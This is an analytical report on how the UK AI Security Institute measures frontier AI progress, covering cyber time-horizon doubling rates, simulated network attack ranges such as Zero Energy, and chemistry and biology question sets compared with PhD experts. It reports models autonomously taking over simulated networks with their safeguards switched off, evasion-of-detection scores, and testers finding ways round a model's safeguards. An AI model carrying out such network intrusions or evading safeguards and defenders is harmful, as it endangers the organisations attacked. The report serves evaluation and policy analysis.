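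One simple explanation for why success falls with task length is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, so its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes its title from this idea. If the pattern held exactly, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's gap is wider, perhaps because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so models fail some short ones and solve some long ones.

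The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which means assuming a constant doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, METR found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At 80% reliability it was 204 days, so the choice of success level hardly affected the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises all the horizons together.

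### Human time as a yardstick

For the Trends Report, AISI used expert estimates of how long tasks take. By May 2026, it had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and still used estimates for the rest. METR has measured times for a larger share of its tasks, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite use an expert's estimate because METR could not get a valid measurement.

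If the experts guessed every task at half its true length, every horizon would be half its true value, but the doubling time would still be right. The doubling time is wrong if the error differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the experts estimated that short tasks take five minutes when they really take ten, but judged the long ones correctly. A rise in the horizon from 5 to 80 minutes over two years would look like four doublings, one every six months. The true rise would be from 10 to 80 minutes, which is three doublings, one every eight months.

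Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench whose human times are also estimates. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days from it, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They found that the estimates were too low, especially for the easiest problems, which makes weak models look weaker and growth look faster. It is unclear whether the institute's experts also misjudged the times, or in which direction.

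The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. When METR timed people on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The same model could therefore have a horizon of one hour based on the contractors' times but several minutes based on the staff's.

An independent study of cyber tasks found a much shorter horizon than the institute did. In June 2025, Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. The institute puts the horizon at over an hour at about the same date. Peters used different tasks and human times, and allowed only one attempt per task. His doubling time of roughly five months also differs from the institute's, but by much less than the factor of ten between the horizons.

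### Checking the eight-month figure

The 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The AI Security Institute gives eight months "as an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time.

Those end points are consistent with a doubling time of eight months, but the text doesn't give enough information to derive it. Going from 10 to 60 minutes is a sixfold increase, or about 2.6 doublings, which over some 28 months means one doubling every 11 months. Doubling every eight months would multiply the horizon by about 11 in the same period, for example from about six minutes to about 68. Those values also fit the wording "less than ten minutes" and "over an hour", and a line fitted to all the points need not pass through the first and last ones.

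The institute gives its doubling time as an upper bound, so progress may have been faster than its line shows. That would fit its general warning that its tests may understate what models can do. The institute doesn't explain how it arrived at the bound, and in the executive summary it omits the qualification and states that the length is "doubling roughly every eight months".

The executive summary also opens with a looser version, in which "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The doubling applies to the length of task that models can finish. A success rate cannot keep doubling, since it stops at 100%, and doubling the horizon improves it by much less than a factor of two. For a model on the example curve above, three successive doublings of the horizon raise success on a one-hour task from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The data therefore do not support reading the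 summary as saying that AI becomes twice as good at cyber attacks every eight months.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, estimating each task's difficulty from which models solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The institute's trend line up to 2025 covers part of the 2-to-30-minute range, so if cyber tasks behave like software tasks, some of the early growth in task length required little growth in ability.

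This weakens the trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without using task lengths in minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from a simple fit like METR's. The simple fit seems to track ability well but to convert it into somewhat inaccurate lengths in minutes.

### From eight months to 4.7

In its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI dates the eight-month estimate to November 2025 and says it held for both the 50% and the 80% horizon. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

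If the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 5.9. After two years, a one-hour horizon would become eight hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

AISI estimates that, with the token limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If its success rate falls with task length about as it does for the models METR tested, its 50% horizon would be between 64 and 96 minutes, which agrees well with the Trends Report's figure of "over an hour". The two estimates seem to be on roughly the same scale, so a change in the level of the scores is unlikely to explain the faster doubling.

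The difference in start dates is a more likely explanation, since the earlier line begins in early 2023 and the later one in late 2024. The table lists both alongside other estimates made with METR's method. One is by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder reported its results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

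| Estimate | Tasks | Models released since | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Trends Report | Cyber | Early 2023 | 8 | × 2.8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 4.7 | × 5.9 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 2019 | 9.8 | × 2.3 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 2024 | 5.7 | × 4.3 |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 2019 | 6.8 | × 3.4 |
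| AISI, from METR's results | Software | Late 2024 | 4.2 | × 7.2 |

In a single study, Lyptus found that measuring from 2024 instead of 2019 cut its doubling time by 42%. The institute's revision, from eight months to 4.7, was a cut of 41%. A later start date could therefore account for the whole revision, even if the models released between November and February had no effect on it.

The acceleration is still real, because a later start date gives a shorter doubling time only if growth was faster in the later part of the period. At a constant rate, the start date would make no difference apart from noise. But the acceleration may have come earlier than AISI's wording suggests. The numbers fit an earlier change just as well as one over the winter, which is when progress sounds as if it sped up when AISI describes the February figure as "already an acceleration" from the November one. If the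 horizon was six minutes in early 2023 and 68 minutes in mid-2025, and doubled every 4.7 months from the end of 2024, then it was about 28 minutes at the end of 2024 and had been doubling about every ten months until then. The eight-month average would then combine a slow period and a fast one. The apprentice-level success rates have a similar shape, with most of their rise coming after the end of 2024.

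The trend fitted from late 2024 calls for some caution. The start date is sensible because reasoning models work differently from their predecessors, but anyone who starts a trend at the point where growth sped up will find faster growth after it. The shorter period also leaves fewer models to fit. AISI checked how much the result depends on any one model and found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. This check doesn't test the choice of start date or account for errors in the human completion times.

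METR's software results provide a check on at least the human times. Using the same late-2024 start and 80% success level, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, or 4.0 with Claude Mythos Preview included. METR wrote different tasks and timed different people, so a quirk of AISI's task set probably didn't cause the fast trend. The two results aren't fully independent, because they use the same method, the same period and nearly the same models, and METR's suite has included some cybersecurity tasks.

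There is fairly good evidence that growth has accelerated since late 2024, but almost none that it accelerated further between November 2025 and February 2026. Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above the trend line for a 4.7-month doubling time. If task length had doubled at that rate from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, it would have reached only about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The gap is very large even if Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat below the frontier of its day. AISI did not claim a new doubling time from these results, and wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

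### Running out of long tasks

The institute could not answer that question with the tasks it had. The longest one takes an expert 12 hours, and the institute can only measure a model's time horizon if the model fails often enough. The fitting procedure estimates the horizon by finding the task lengths at which the model goes from succeeding to failing. If the model never fails, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so there is no best estimate.

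The newest models still failed some shorter tasks, so AISI could calculate a horizon for them, but with very large error bars at the upper end. Six long tasks are also too few to show that a model is reliable at that length. A model that can solve 80% of all possible eight-hour cyber tasks, and always fails the rest, would solve all six in a random selection about 26% of the time. A perfect score on six tasks is therefore compatible with an 80% horizon of around eight hours or one several times as long. The human completion times are also least reliable for these six tasks, because AISI has only a few timed attempts by people on them.

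Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that AISI cannot compute a horizon. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, which holds scores down too. This is a reasonable way to compare models over time, but some of the latest models' failures occur because the agent runs out of tokens on a task it could have finished. Their horizons therefore partly measure how efficiently they use tokens. AISI and Irregular found in March 2026 that a larger token budget raises horizon estimates, and that newer models make better use of it. The trend line measured under the limit is therefore probably too low at its recent end, and its slope too shallow.

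METR's tasks can measure only slightly longer horizons. The longest take about 30 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that METR's fitting rule excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The two most widely used series of this kind therefore reached their limits within weeks of each other, on the same generation of models.

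Longer tasks would be the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so adding one 40-hour task to the scale would take 160 hours of skilled work, assuming everyone succeeds. Expert estimates are cheaper but reintroduce errors that vary with task length. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with human time as it has so far. A week-long task might be much harder for a model than a day-long one, or it might mostly involve more of the same kind of work.

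The institute's blog index of November 2026 lists no new estimate of the doubling time after the one in May. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network. It described an "acceleration in cyber capabilities" since April and saw no evidence that it would slow down, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That may well be right, but the institute no longer had a working measure of how fast capabilities were growing. A model that solves a new test at the first attempt shows only that the test was too easy to measure its ability.

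## Simulated network attacks, and how a trend differs from a result on a named model

By the spring of 2026 the best models were solving most of the institute's single cyber tasks, and its hardest tests since then have been cyber ranges, or mock networks. Models did poorly on a range in the Trends Report. Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated company network, and by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten a much better protected one in every run they completed. The institute named the models in these later results, so ranges are a good way to compare a trend with a result on a known system.

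### What a range adds to single tasks

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill on one small target. A real attacker has to work through many machines, using what they learn on one to get into the next, for hours or weeks. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain. The chain begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so these tests do not measure whether a model could get in from outside.

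In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said the institute wanted something better than the public challenges it had been adapting because they were too simple and unrealistic and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders do. He described ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. The defensive tools took longer than the rest, and in July 2026 AISI still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts among the things its ranges lacked.

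In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%. With 99% success per step, the chance is 72%. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can retry a failed step and a single hard step may stop every attempt. But it explains why the completion rate on a range can jump while the number of steps completed rises more gradually.

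### Three flags out of nine

The range chart in the Trends Report has one row for each model but doesn't name the models. It covers the first three of nine flags in one range. The AI Security Institute rated each flag's difficulty by the complexity of the sequence of actions needed to find it. The institute reports that models could increasingly find the easiest of the three flags, but that success on the second and third remained low. The report's text gives no percentages and no results for the other six flags.

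The institute presents this as evidence that models struggle with challenges that need success at several stages. However, it tested each flag in isolation, so the chart doesn't show whether a model that found one flag could carry on to the next. High scores would have been harder to interpret for that reason, but the conclusion still holds, because a model that rarely finds the second flag by itself will rarely get past it in a longer attack. If a model found the three flags 80%, 20% and 10% of the time separately, it would find all three in a row in at most 10% of attempts, and in 1.6% if success on one flag didn't affect success on the others.

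The institute does not identify the range either. It had only two ranges in May 2026, and it has since published results for named models on them, so the nine flags may come from an earlier version of one of these. If so, the low scores of 2025 and the complete attacks of 2026 belong to the same series, but outsiders can't connect the two sets of results.

### The first complete attacks

The first of the results on named models came out in April 2026. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The gap between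 the two models therefore looks wider when they are compared by whether they finished than by how many steps they completed.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the institute's time-horizon tests. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. AISI gave the older models on the same chart less opportunity. It stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens and gave several others only five attempts at the full budget.

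Mythos Preview failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure does not show how well it attacks industrial systems. A few weeks later, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

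The table shows these results and those on "Zero Energy", the range the institute reported on in December. The last column is a 95% interval for the model's true success rate on that range, calculated only from the number of successes and attempts.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
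| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close to each other. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the first in three, but if the two were equally good, nine successes would be split at least that unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, which the first version never solved, is better evidence that the model had improved.

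AISI concludes from the two checkpoints that a model's capability can jump without a new release. Anyone who quotes Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones needs to say which checkpoint it comes from, because the two scores are 30 percentage points apart.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview, AISI began building harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to build with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Its designers followed many of the usual recommendations for a secure network and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not plant a weak route for models to find. The agent's goal was to gain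 administrative control of the research systems, and it received no hints.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it was faster. The "five hours" in headlines such as Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* refers to the fastest of the 12 runs, which cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long, and the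 2.5-million-token cap used in the time-horizon tests would have ended it after about 3% of the tokens it needed.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. De Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* relays, in Romanian, a statement in which the institute says cyber capabilities grew faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

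The people with the best data on the trend repeatedly underestimated it, which is decent evidence that progress sped up in 2026, or at least that it was faster than the earlier trend suggested. The missed forecast for Zero Energy is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depended on how hard the range was as well as how good the models were, and the range the models attacked was easier than the one the institute had designed.

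#### The misconfiguration

A fault in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models had no login details, but had more access than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that they began from "a position of assumed compromise".

Because of this fault, the result doesn't show that the models can break through a hardened network's outer layer, though it still supports the claim that they can take over the inside of one. The earlier ranges also started with the attacker already inside, so in this respect Zero Energy was closer to them than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol probably started from the same position, in which case the fault doesn't explain the gap between the models. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation and two starting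 positions, one outside the network and one inside.

#### The other caveats

Several other conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the models' cyber abilities for the public. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI ran the tests with the internet off, which limits what an agent can look up but is an understandable precaution after the August incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes that incident, when the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

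Other test conditions may have understated what the models could do for an attacker. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it regards the results as a minimum.

The network itself could bias the result in either direction. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. It has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in a real company. Those systems are often the easiest to attack, so Zero Energy may well be harder to attack than an ordinary firm of the same size, even if it is easier than a bank with a good security team.

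Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This may be partly due to the range rather than the models, since an agent has less reason to do its own research when a designer has planted a way in. But GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range, so the Astra models must have had some new ability.

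#### A second tester

Because AISI named the models, readers can compare its results with those of others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers two of the same three models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the security firm's own tests. The difference between them was small on single tasks. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. The difference was much larger on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra scored 11 out of 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.

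Irregular also tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection, and found that the newer model had hardly improved, scoring 52% against the older model's 51%. A model can therefore become much better at taking over a network while remaining about as likely to be noticed. The AISI result alone can't show this, because the largest gap in Zero Energy was that it had nobody to evade.

The two testers seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can attack hardened targets. Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and the same model solved it every time. Most likely, the testers mean different things by "hardened", since Zero Energy had some protections switched off and a fault that let the models get further in. Budgets and scaffolds may also have differed.

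### From named reports to anonymous ones and back

The institute's first detailed reports on single models, from joint tests with its American counterpart in late 2024, also named the models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than other models in biological research, engineering and reasoning, but that the testers found several ways round its safeguards. It says they found o1 comparable overall to OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, with similar cyber risks, though weaker in general reasoning and coding and prone to problems with its tools. By early 2026, Raconteur counted only these two detailed evaluations, alongside tests of 22 anonymous models. The Trends Report also kept its models anonymous, while the April post on Mythos Preview again named the model tested.

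AISI gives no reason for the change, but an obvious one is that Mythos Preview was already in the news. Anthropic had announced the model itself and withheld it from the public for fear of what it could do. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, notes that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. An anonymous result would have been of little use to people trying to judge Anthropic's claims about the model.

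### What each kind of publication can settle

| | Trend from unnamed models | Result on a named model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How fast is the best available AI improving at a kind of task? | What could this version of this model do in this test? |
| Sample | Many models over two years, usually on many tasks | A few models on one range, about ten attempts each |
| Main uncertainty | Choice of models and tasks, release dates, shape of the curve | Luck between attempts, and how far the result carries over to other networks |
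| Caveats | General ones that apply to a whole series | Specific ones, such as a fault in the network or disabled safeguards |
| Who can check or contest it | The institute, and perhaps developers in private | The developer, and other testers with access to the model |
| Decision it can inform | How much to invest in defences and tests over several years | How to restrict one model, and what defenders should do now |

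Twelve successes in 12 runs are stronger evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy than a trend line with wide error bars would be. But all 12 runs had the same target, so they count as only one observation about company networks in general. A set of 70 short tasks gives a better idea of how a model performs across a field, even though each task is much less like a real attack.

For the same reason, AISI does not use its ranges to calculate time horizons. It had two in May, and three are still too few to establish a trend. Partial progress on Zero Energy is also hard to score. The Last Ones has 32 planned steps, so AISI can count how many a model completes even if it fails. Zero Energy has no planned route and so no fixed list of steps to count. The published results record only whether a model solved it, so they don't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got.

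Another reason a series of named results can't replace a trend is that the institute chooses which results to write up, and record-breaking models are the most likely to get their own post. Someone who followed only these posts would read about Mythos Preview and the Astra models but miss any release in between that didn't improve on earlier models. The Trends Report's line reflects such releases, at least in principle, by staying flat when they appear.

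Results on named models can be published sooner than trend reports. By April 2026, four months after the Trends Report appeared, its statement that models struggle with multi-stage attacks was out of date. A government that relied on it then would have known that capabilities were growing but badly underestimated how capable models had become.

#### Who can contest a result

A developer who thinks AISI misjudged its named model can publish its own figures, and so can any other tester with access, as Irregular's report shows. These checks are limited because the ranges are private and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra refuses requests that the tested version accepted. But someone could still show that a result on a named model is wrong, whereas a critic of a trend across unnamed models can only object to the method.

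Publishing results on named models may make companies less willing to work with the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so a company that dislikes a result can decline to submit its next model. No published evidence shows that this has happened because of a named result, and companies welcome some results. AISI found that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's own decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Voluntary sharing also determines which models can be named. The December report covers only three OpenAI models. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, but until it does, the result does not show whether OpenAI is ahead.

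#### Decisions

A government needs to know the trend to plan anything that takes years, such as training security staff, replacing old systems or passing a law. In a 2026 open letter to business leaders, UK government ministers say the trajectory is clear and ask companies to plan for a rapid increase in AI capabilities over the next year. A test of one model could not justify that request, because the request concerns models that do not exist yet.

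A result on a named model is better suited to decisions about a system that already exists. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen safeguards before a wider release. On the same day as the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, install security updates within hours instead of days, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

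Neither kind of publication certifies a model, since the institute isn't a regulator and doesn't approve or ban anything. Raconteur also reports the objection that testing bodies in different countries use different methods, so their results can't be used to call a model safe or unsafe. That is true, but common methods would not be enough either. Zero Energy shows that two models are dangerous if someone removes their safeguards and gives them a foothold in a network that nobody is watching. Whether they are safe to sell depends mostly on how likely those conditions are, which a cyber range cannot measure. If the models had failed, we would know even less about whether they are safe, since GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

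The next ranges are likely to have defenders. AISI wrote in April that environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models or assess trends. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches a similar view from its own tests and recommends environments with active defenders. Such ranges would fill the largest gap in the Zero Energy result, but scores would then also depend on how good the defenders are. To compare models over time, AISI would have to keep the defence the same across tests, even as real defenders improve.

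The institute can report trends and also name the models behind them. Its chart for The Last Ones already plots named models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and its May update on time horizons names models alongside the doubling time. Readers of that update can see which models raise the curve and look up what other testers found about each one.

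## Chemistry and biology questions: what it means to beat PhD-level experts

The AI Security Institute measures models against people in chemistry and biology, whereas in cyber security it mostly measures them against tasks. The comparison with people led to the boldest heading in the institute's launch post, that AI models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise". The evidence for this claim comes from two sets of written questions. On the biology set, the specialists scored 38% and the best model scored about 61%. The significance of this large lead depends on who the specialists were, how they worked and how the institute marked the answers.

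### The questions and the people who answered them

The two sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, each contain more than 280 questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools, and the subject in general. Models have to write their own answers, usually 100 to 400 words long. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a 2024 post on the institute's method, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer this format to multiple choice because it is closer to how people use a chatbot, and because a model can't find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. They try to write each question from the point of view of a particular kind of user. For example, a novice's question may contain a common misconception that a good answer has to correct.

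Each set includes a subset on troubleshooting, which covers problems that come up when people set up an experiment or check whether it has worked. A separate test, which includes images, simulates a novice trying to follow written laboratory instructions who needs help with, for example, identifying colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. It has three tasks, two in bacteriology and one in virology, and each model attempted each task 20 times.

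The experts had PhDs in relevant topics or were what the AI Security Institute calls "equivalent professionals". Its example is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, which is an odd qualification for questions about laboratory technique. The institute doesn't say how many experts there were or what share of them had no PhD.

The institute keeps the questions and the details of high-risk tasks private, so models are unlikely to have learned the answers from their training text. But outsiders can't judge whether a typical question needs insight or only a fact that is hard to find.

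### Turning the headlines back into marks

The institute reports most of these results as relative scores, which give the gap between model and experts as a share of the experts' score. The model's own score is therefore the experts' score multiplied by one plus the relative score. In biology, where experts scored 38%, the relative score of −0.4 in 2022 corresponds to a model score of about 23%, and +0.6 in 2025 to about 61%. For troubleshooting, the institute reports a lead of almost 90% over an expert score of 44%, so the model scored about 83%. Charts in the PDF edition instead show the model's score divided by the experts', with the experts at 1.0, so a result of +0.6 in the text appears as 1.6 on the chart.

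The highest possible relative score depends on how well the experts do. A perfect model would be 127% better than experts who get 44% of the marks, because 56 divided by 44 is 1.27, but only 56% better than experts who get 64%. The table shows this limit for each test, along with the score a model would need to be "60% better" than the experts.

| Test | Experts' score | Score needed to be 60% better | Largest possible lead |
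|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 61% | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 77% | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 70% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | 61% | 163% |
| Images, task A (bacteriology) | 42% | 67% | 138% |
| Images, task B (virology) | 48% | 77% | 108% |
| Images, task C (bacteriology) | 64% | Impossible | 56% |

Leads over experts on different tests are therefore not comparable. The institute writes that models have long since exceeded the biology experts, with chemistry "quickly catching up". But a model that scored 61% on both sets of questions would beat the biology experts' score by 60% and the chemistry experts' score by only 27%, because the chemistry experts did better on their test. This difference could explain some or all of chemistry's apparent lag.

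The best troubleshooting score is 83%, so it can rise by at most 17 percentage points, and by less if some questions are ambiguous or have faulty marking guidance. Its trend line will therefore have to flatten soon, even if models keep getting better at the skill.

Any error in the experts' score also affects the relative score, and the institute reports each expert score as a single number with no margin of error. If another group of biologists had scored 45%, the model's 61% would be a lead of 36% instead of 60%. The launch post gives the biology baseline as an average of "40-50%" in the text and 38% in the caption. The range is probably a loose summary of both subjects, since the chemists scored 48%.

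### When models overtook the experts

The PDF edition of the AI Security Institute's report dates most of the crossings to a quarter:

| Test | First model above the experts |
|---|---|
| Biology questions | First quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting in writing | Mid-2024 |
| Chemistry questions | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | Second quarter of 2025, in two of the three tasks |

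The first date fits what the institute published at the time. In May of that year, AISI (2024) reported how five models already in public use had answered over 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. Most did about as well as the experts, but one gave incomplete answers more often than they did, and another was slightly weaker. The institute doesn't say whether these questions were an early version of the two sets in the Trends Report, but both results suggest that the best models had matched the experts by the spring of 2024 and were not yet far better.

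By late 2025, every frontier model the institute tested was better than the experts at troubleshooting. The trend line doesn't show this because it follows only the best model. For a security institute, this may matter more than the first time a model beat the experts. If only one model has a skill, its developer can restrict that model, but restricting one model does little to prevent misuse once all the leading models have the skill.

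Models took about a year longer to beat the experts on image questions. Until shortly before they did, the institute found their advice far worse than what a novice could get from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. One likely reason is that models learn mostly from text, and people write about contaminated cultures much more often than they publish labelled photographs of them.

The image result is also the narrowest of the four. The claim in the chart's title, that AI models "can now provide PhD-level troubleshooting advice from images", is based on three tasks. Twenty attempts at each give a good estimate of how a model does on those three, but not of how it would do on others. The number of tasks on which a model beats the experts also depends heavily on how well the experts did. A model that scored 50% on all three would beat the experts on the tasks where they scored 42% and 48%,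 but not on the one where they scored 64%.

### Does a higher score mean more knowledge than a PhD?

A PhD covers a narrow field. Someone who spent four years studying plant viruses may know little about purifying proteins, and nobody specialises in everything that 280 questions can cover. The institute says its experts had PhDs in relevant topics, but it doesn't say whether each question went to someone in the right field.

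Whether experts answer questions outside their own fields could greatly affect the comparison. Suppose the questions are spread evenly over ten fields, and each of ten experts scores 80% in their own field and 33% in the other nine. Each expert then averages about 38%, the same as the biology baseline, and a model that scores 61% beats all ten of them. If each expert instead answers only the questions in their own field, the group scores 80%, well above the model's 61%.

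The right comparison depends on the question. For misuse, comparing a model with a single expert is reasonable, though it may assume more help than a novice with bad intentions would otherwise have, since such a person is unlikely to have even one biologist to consult, let alone ten. Testing the claim that models know more than PhDs requires a comparison with specialists answering questions on their own subjects, which the Trends Report doesn't provide.

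The objection that the experts lacked time or tools is weaker, at least if conditions were the same as in the earlier tests, where AISI let experts search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with plenty of time and web access could represent the upper limit of human performance. But the groups were small. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on advanced chemistry or on automating laboratory work, and 11 people divided the advanced biology questions among them.

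Experts who were allowed an hour did not necessarily work for the full hour. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen tried paying a fee for each answer plus a bonus for each correct one, but some people who thought a question was too hard typed a short wrong answer and moved on. The institute has since tried to use people it has worked with for a long time, and it asks colleagues to look for ways to cheat its payment schemes before large experiments. Any experts who still gave up early will have lowered the baseline and raised the models' relative scores.

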